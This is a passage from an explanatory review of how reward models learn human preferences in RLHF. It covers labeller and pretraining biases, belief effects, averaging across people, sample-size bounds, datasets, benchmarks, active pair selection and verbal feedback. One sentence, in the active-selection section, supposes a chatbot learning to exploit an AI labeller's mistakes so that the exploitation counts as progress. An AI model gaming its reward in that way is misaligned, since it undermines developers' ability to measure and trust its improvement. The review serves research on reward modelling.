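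The wording of the question also affected the scores. "Depends" scored well as both the best and the worst thing, and many fragments scored badly as both, so the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best". When the question was about the best thing, most models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the average pattern reversed. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking labellers only which reply is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to tell bad replies from terrible ones. They did not test this by collecting both kinds of label.

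### Which biases come from labellers?

Common English words also tended to score higher, and did so in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing. Much of this was because positive words are more common. After controlling for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Labellers have no obvious reason to prefer common words as such. The effect more likely comes from pretraining, where a language model learns how often each word occurs.

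In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same 77,000 comparisons and tracked the gap described earlier, between Gemma's preference for relationship words and Llama's for achievement words. The gap narrowed over about the first third of training and changed little after that.

Repeating the training with more data, from another source, narrowed the gap between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, out of a tested range of 13,000 to 106,000, to remove most of it. A reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another research group differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that group had used a training method designed to preserve abilities from pretraining.

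This design identifies biases that differ between pretrained models, but not biases that all of them share, because these could come from the labellers or from similar pretraining text. Wu took another approach and swapped half the labels at random, so that they carried no information about what people preferred. Yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and reply length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. A reward model can therefore come to favour long replies without learning this from labellers, although the labellers' choices also show a preference for longer replies.

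The cause of the low scores for identity groups is still uncertain. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for these groups appear disproportionately in unsafe replies, which labellers reject for other reasons. If so, labellers may not have objected to the groups themselves, just as Community Alignment's labellers probably didn't object to sustainability. Researchers could test this by training the same pretrained model with and without the comparisons that mention these groups.

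### Beliefs and instructions change the choices

Labellers' choices also depend on what they think the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it drives badly, so a labeller's choice reflects how well they think the car drives as well as what they want from a journey.

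In a simpler version, the safe option earns nothing, while the risky one leads to a second decision that earns +10 or −10. A labeller who assumes perfect decisions expects +10 and chooses the risky option. If the trained system makes the right decision only 40% of the time, the risky option is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the labeller's advice is harmful even though the labeller and the developer want the same thing.

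Under simplifying assumptions, including error-free choices, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total expected reward. Here γ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is ten times the original error. They also found in a study that changing participants' beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their choices.

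*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of deliberately changing people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained participants in a rule, as described earlier, showed them the quantities the rule uses, or reworded the question. Training and showing the quantities both made people follow the intended rule closely, at least in the setting where they had learned it. Rewording worked for some rules and settings but not others. Training in one of the two rules had no detectable effect when participants had to apply it in a new setting, possibly because the task was too tiring.

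Such changes can either correct the measurement or change what it measures. Telling a labeller the truth about the car's abilities corrects it, because this removes a factual mistake and leaves the labeller free to decide which journey is better. Teaching a labeller to judge paths by total reward instead of regret changes the question the labeller is answering. The answers become easier for the developer to interpret, but they no longer show how the labeller would have judged the paths unprompted.

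Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. This was easy in their experiments because the game set the rewards, such as +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Real labellers bring their own values, and nobody can look these up to check that an instruction left them unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people don't always report their own preferences. In some studies, labellers who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

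Developers sometimes change the labels themselves. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 arena comparisons that most strongly showed people voting against refusals. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% of safety questions right on a standard test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Reversing the labels may well be a good decision, but the arena visitors did prefer the unsafe replies, so the new labels express the developer's view of what the chatbot should do.

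### Whose preferences disappear in the average?

Most reward models learn one set of preferences for everyone. In the Community Alignment dataset, labellers as a group strongly prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. This was by far the most divisive feature they found. A chatbot optimised for the average would give everyone lists. Other preferences varied with labellers' country, gender and politics, so the average also depends on which groups supply the most labels.

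A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry model can favour the reply that most labellers like less, because its scores depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose 55% of labellers slightly prefer reply A and pick it 60% of the time, while 45% strongly prefer reply B and pick it 95% of the time. A then wins only about 35% of comparisons, so B scores higher. If everyone with the same preferences always chose the reply they preferred, however slightly, A would win 55% of comparisons and score higher. Forced choices reflect the strength of a preference only through how inconsistently people choose.

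An average can also fail when the right answer depends on the person asking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models predicted 58.8% of users' choices about replies to their own questions, hardly better than always guessing the more common choice. An AI model acting as judge did about as well, at 59.6%. These automatic judges picked personalised replies much more often than users did. When the chatbot was instructed to use personal details wherever possible, users preferred the impersonal reply in 49% of comparisons and the personalised one in 35%.

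Developers can keep some of these differences by giving each labeller separate weights. Movva and colleagues did this only for preferences about paragraphs and lists, to avoid making a chatbot that tells people whatever suits their politics. With 16 conversations from each person, the separate weights raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by 1.1 points. The gain is small partly because most people already share the majority's taste, so an average accuracy score barely reflects how much the chatbot has improved for the rest.

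## How many comparisons does it take to learn what people value?

Movva and colleagues could personalise a reward model with 16 conversations per person because they adjusted only one preference, between paragraphs and lists. A fuller model of someone's values has many more weights, and each choice between two replies reveals little about any of them.

### What one comparison is worth

A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries that much only if the developer has no idea which reply will win and the labeller always picks the better one. Suppose the developer knows that one reply is better by one unit of utility, but not which. Under the Bradley-Terry model the labeller picks the better reply 73% of the time, so the choice carries only 0.16 bits. With a gap of two units it carries 0.47 bits.

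Wider gaps help less than this suggests, because the developer can often predict them. If the developer is already 95% sure which reply will win, the labeller's choice provides at most 0.29 bits of information. Pairs are most informative when the labeller has a firm preference that the developer can't predict.

### Features, comparisons and error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

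average squared error ≤ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / n

Here C is a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. The error is the gap between the predicted and true differences in reward, averaged over the pairs that labellers compared. It is roughly proportional to d/n, much as the error in a classification image grows with the number of pixels and shrinks with the number of trials.

If most pairs are close calls, standard logistic regression theory implies that the average squared error in a predicted reward difference is about 4d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 20 features and 2,000 comparisons, that is 0.04, so a typical error is 0.2. An error of this size can lead to a prediction of 55% when the true chance is 50%. Halving the error takes 8,000 comparisons in total. With 2,000 features, reducing the error to 0.2 takes 200,000 comparisons.

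An average across features hides poor estimates of the weights on features where the compared replies differ little. Suppose the 20 features are uncorrelated, and the replies differ with a standard deviation of 1 on 19 of them but only 0.1 on the last. After 2,000 comparisons, the typical error is about 0.045 in each of the first 19 weights and 0.45 in the last. Estimating the last weight as well as the others would take 100 times as many comparisons. If the replies never differ on that feature, its weight can't be estimated from any number of comparisons.

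*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between replies written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, almost always expressed secular values and put self-expression ahead of economic and physical security. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed security-minded values. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when one model wrote four deliberately diverse replies, the method used to build the Community Alignment dataset. Standard training methods learned preferences for these values much better from the diverse replies than from the replies of all 21 models.

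Two replies are harder to rank correctly when the gap between their rewards is small. By the d/n rule, halving the gap means about four times as many comparisons are needed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a more general bound that depends on this gap and on how well the comparisons connect the replies. If no chain of comparisons links two replies, they can't be ranked against each other, however many choices are collected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities to analyse datasets in which one reply in each pair is the best of several candidates.

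Reward estimates that are accurate on average can still lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. An output that labellers rarely compare can get a high estimate by chance, and picking the highest estimate tends to select such outputs. Penalising rarely compared outputs makes the loss in this case shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

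### Why large networks can learn from limited data

A reward model can have billions of parameters, and the d/n rule would require billions of comparisons if each one counted as a separate feature. But pretraining has already supplied most of the features, such as whether a reply is polite or answers the question, so labellers' choices are needed mainly to learn how much each feature counts. Zhu and colleagues make this explicit by taking their features from the last layer of a pretrained model and learning only the weights on top. In practice, developers usually adjust the layers below as well.

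Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained one reward model on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and another on votes from its mathematics board alone. On a test of real users' choices between chatbot replies, the first scored 62.8% and the second 62.9%. Votes on mathematical answers can't contain much information about what makes a good travel recommendation, so the network had probably learned most of what it needed before it was trained on the votes.

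### How large are the datasets, and do more labels help?

Recent datasets range from thousands of comparisons to tens of millions. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces one of the smaller ones, in which users spent at least a minute trying out two AI-built websites before voting. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has four judgements of every pair. The largest is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which pools public data from more than 40 sources.

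| Dataset | Comparisons | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | Users of a website |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | Experts and crowdworkers |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | People in five countries |
| WorldPM | about 15 million | Forum voters |
| SynPref-40M | 40 million | Mostly AI models |

Only a small part of a large dataset may cover the group a developer wants to study. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset about values, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil, counting only prompts that participants wrote themselves.

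Whether more labels help depends on what the test measures. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million forum comparisons. All of the models got steadily better at spotting replies with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. Scores on tests of subjective preference showed no trend at any size. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models became less sensitive to style during training, while some of these tests reward longer or richer replies. If so, the flat scores could hide a real improvement. Another possible explanation is that forum voters and the people behind the tests want different things.

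The quality of the labels can matter more than their number. In an early version of their experiment, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons and got no improvement over the model they had started with. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. They also tried three ways of having people check labels, using a model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 as the baseline. The score rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two replies, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good reply needed, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools.

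Reversing the labels on the discarded pairs and adding them back even improved the results. The people and AI models who checked the original labels had judged them wrong, and the benchmarks may share the checkers' standards. The improvement is reassuring for facts and code, but for matters of taste it may only mean that the benchmarks reward the kind of reply the checkers prefer.

Random errors in the labels slow learning. Aouad and colleagues repeated their simulation of reward optimisation with 300,000 noisy choices, about a third of which differed from the simulated labeller's true preference. The gain still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the fit was looser, and they suspect that noisy labels need larger samples to show the pattern clearly. On such a curve, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 increases the gain by only about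 3%. This is consistent with the d/n rule, which concerns the error in a fixed set of weights, not how good a reply the developer can find.

### Benchmarks, new topics and new people

Developers usually test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pairs with an accepted answer. Liu and colleagues found that as scores on the best-known benchmark, RewardBench, rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On everyday subjective preferences, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, and two models 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored almost the same.

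Testing a model on pairs held back from the training data isn't a full check either. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that this shows only whether the model has learned the preferences in that source, with its particular prompts, reply styles and labelling rules. A developer who wants to know about people's values should test the model on topics and people that don't appear in the training data.

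Reward models are still only moderately accurate at predicting varied preferences. The best of 24 models in *RMGAP* (2026) got 69.97% of pairs right. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best models reached 70–75% without information about the user, while a judge that received the user's criteria reached 98–99%. Those criteria also define the right answers, so the near-perfect score is unsurprising. But it does show that the other models score lower on this benchmark because they lack information about the user, not because the labels are inconsistent.

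More labels from the same people can't make up for sampling too few people. Suppose half a population picks lists over paragraphs 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, so the true average is 60%. A developer who collects 100 choices from each of 100 people will typically misestimate that average by 2.0 percentage points, mostly because of who happened to take part. Unlimited choices from the same 100 people would hardly reduce this error. Spreading the same 10,000 choices over 10,000 people would cut it to 0.5 points.

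*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for reward models. With a fixed number of labellers, some error remains however many choices each one makes. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a newly drawn person.

Personalising a model requires several choices from the same person. Barreto and colleagues therefore learn a set of features from everybody's data and then estimate only how a new person weights them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests a similar method with 40 choices per person, and notes that more features describe people better but need more data from each. By the 4d/n rule, 40 choices and ten features leave a typical error of about one unit of reward, enough to predict a 73% chance of a choice when the true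 chance is 50%. Starting from the average person's weights would reduce this error but make unusual people look more typical than they are.

### Asking about the most informative pair

In active selection, earlier answers determine which pair the labeller sees next. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a version from Google DeepMind:

1. Build a reward model with 100 extra output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own scores. Random starting values make the heads differ until the data bring them together.
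2. Have the chatbot write 16 replies to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
3. For every pair, compute each head's probability that the first reply wins, and select the pair for which these probabilities vary most.
4. Ask the labeller to choose. After 64 such choices, update the heads and the chatbot, and start again.

Disagreement between heads is a better guide to which pair to ask about than uncertainty alone. If every head gives the first reply a 50% chance of being preferred, the labeller's answer doesn't favour any head over another. If half the heads give it 95% and the other half 5%, the average is also 50%, but the answer provides about 0.71 bits of information on which half is right. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The method would skip the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and ask about "positive"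 and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system did as well as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction in choices at a million choices, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments. The tenfold reduction also combines the effects of two changes. The ordinary system collected all its choices before training, while the new one kept updating the chatbot and asking about its latest replies, and also actively selected which replies to compare. Updating without active selection already gave a large improvement.

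The labeller in these experiments was another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and, unlike a person's, were not affected by boredom. It also judged the final results, so if the chatbot learned to exploit the labeller's mistakes, the experiment would have counted that as progress.

Other results are mixed. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports higher rewards than random selection on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions, but a rival selection method did worse than random with one of the two language models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting pairs had almost no advantage over using random ones and made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long. They suggest that current chatbots' replies are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to be informative.

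The result from Oh and colleagues doesn't rule out the approach of Asghari and colleagues. Oh and colleagues chose prompts for which the chatbot's replies were least predictable, then pairs of replies with the largest estimated difference in reward. The preferred reply in those pairs may have been easy to predict. They used AI judges and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection did help one small model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs. Selection might also be worth the extra computing time if each label came from a highly paid expert.

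Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, refine the idea by choosing comparisons to reduce only the uncertainty that matters for improving the chatbot. Learning which of two terrible replies is worse is of little use if the chatbot will never give either.

Active selection can also miss some of what people value. The 100 heads share one underlying network, so they can all make the same mistake. If pretraining has biased every head toward long replies, their predictions will agree about length, and the system may never select comparisons that test whether people prefer longer replies. It also cannot test for values that none of the 16 replies expresses.

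The selected pairs are also a biased sample of what people see, because they leave out pairs with obvious answers. A developer who used them to measure how often labellers agree, or how much most people care about tone, would get the wrong figure. Keeping some randomly chosen pairs for measurement avoids this problem and also helps check for the blind spot.

### Getting more from each response

A developer can also get more information from each question by asking for more than a choice between two replies. Picking the best of four replies gives up to 2 bits of information, and ranking all four gives up to 4.6. But people may compare several options less carefully than two, as with the Brief-RC's 12 faces. *ResponseRank* also uses the strength of each preference, which distinguishes a near tie from a clear win.

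*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists corrections and comments in ordinary language as forms of feedback. If someone edits a reply by deleting two paragraphs and softening one sentence, the edits show which parts were at fault, whereas a choice between replies shows only that something was wrong. Written reasons can also identify the fault, and 44% of the judgements in Community Alignment include one. A general principle such as "prefer the shorter reply if both are correct" could settle thousands of comparisons.

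Dialogue can help people work out such principles. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, nine decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone.

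Each person first commented on a few varied examples. The language model GPT-3.5 then suggested which features the person seemed to be using and others they might consider, and the person responded. After one more example that was hard for the model to classify, the model used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new cases. Participants then labelled 50 cases themselves, some of which served as the test.

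Blair and colleagues compared the dialogue with a condition in which the same language model was given only the examples and the person's comments on them. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, using either each person's labels separately or everyone's labels together.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue (4 or 6 examples) | 68% | 65% |
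| Same examples, no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person (30 labels) | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone (30 labels each) | 48% | 77% |

The figures are balanced accuracy in the first study and ordinary accuracy in the second. Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both, though the second gain is uncertain because that study had only nine people (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 points). The dialogue predicted better than the networks on respect, where participants disagreed more and used 12 different features between them, but clearly worse on the car, where most participants wanted to minimise deaths and follow traffic rules.

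The dialogue needed fewer examples than labelling did, which matters if examples are hard to produce, but it didn't save the participants any time. In the first study, the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes, while labelling all 50 cases took less than 14. At that pace, the 30 labels for a network would take about eight minutes.

### Do words bring in new bias?

In interviews, several participants in the first study said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so some of the system's 9-point advantage may come from having influenced the views it then had to predict. Blair and colleagues regard such changes as a benefit, since people often form preferences by reflecting on them. A person might endorse the new definition, but different suggestions might have led the same person to another one. Researchers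 could test this by having people label cases before and after the dialogue, and by giving different people different suggestions.

Verbal answers also reflect what people think they value, which may differ from what drives their choices. For example, a labeller may sincerely say that length doesn't matter and still pick the longer reply. One participant in the second study decided several hard cases on "vibes", which no stated principle would capture. In the studies that Axt and colleagues reviewed, self-report and reverse correlation led to the same conclusion only about half the time. Most of Wu's participants accepted and explained choices they had never made.

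A developer can check labellers' statements and choices against each other, using the statements to identify features to consider and the choices to estimate how much weight each feature gets. When the two conflict, the statement might be the better guide to a labeller's values if, for example, they would call their own preference for long replies a mistake. The choice might be the better guide if the statement is only what they think they ought to say. Collecting more statements or choices won't settle which one to trust.

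Efficient methods don't remove this sort of error. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 20 features, labellers' biases shift the estimated reward differences by a typical 0.3 units from what the labellers value. Sampling error and bias together then give a typical error of 0.36 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.31 after 20,000, and more comparisons can't bring it below 0.3. A method that needs a tenth as many comparisons would reach 0.31 after 2,000. Even with ordinary comparisons, though, bias is the larger part of the error after about 900. Beyond that point, giving labellers time to check the facts could improve the estimate more than collecting further choices.
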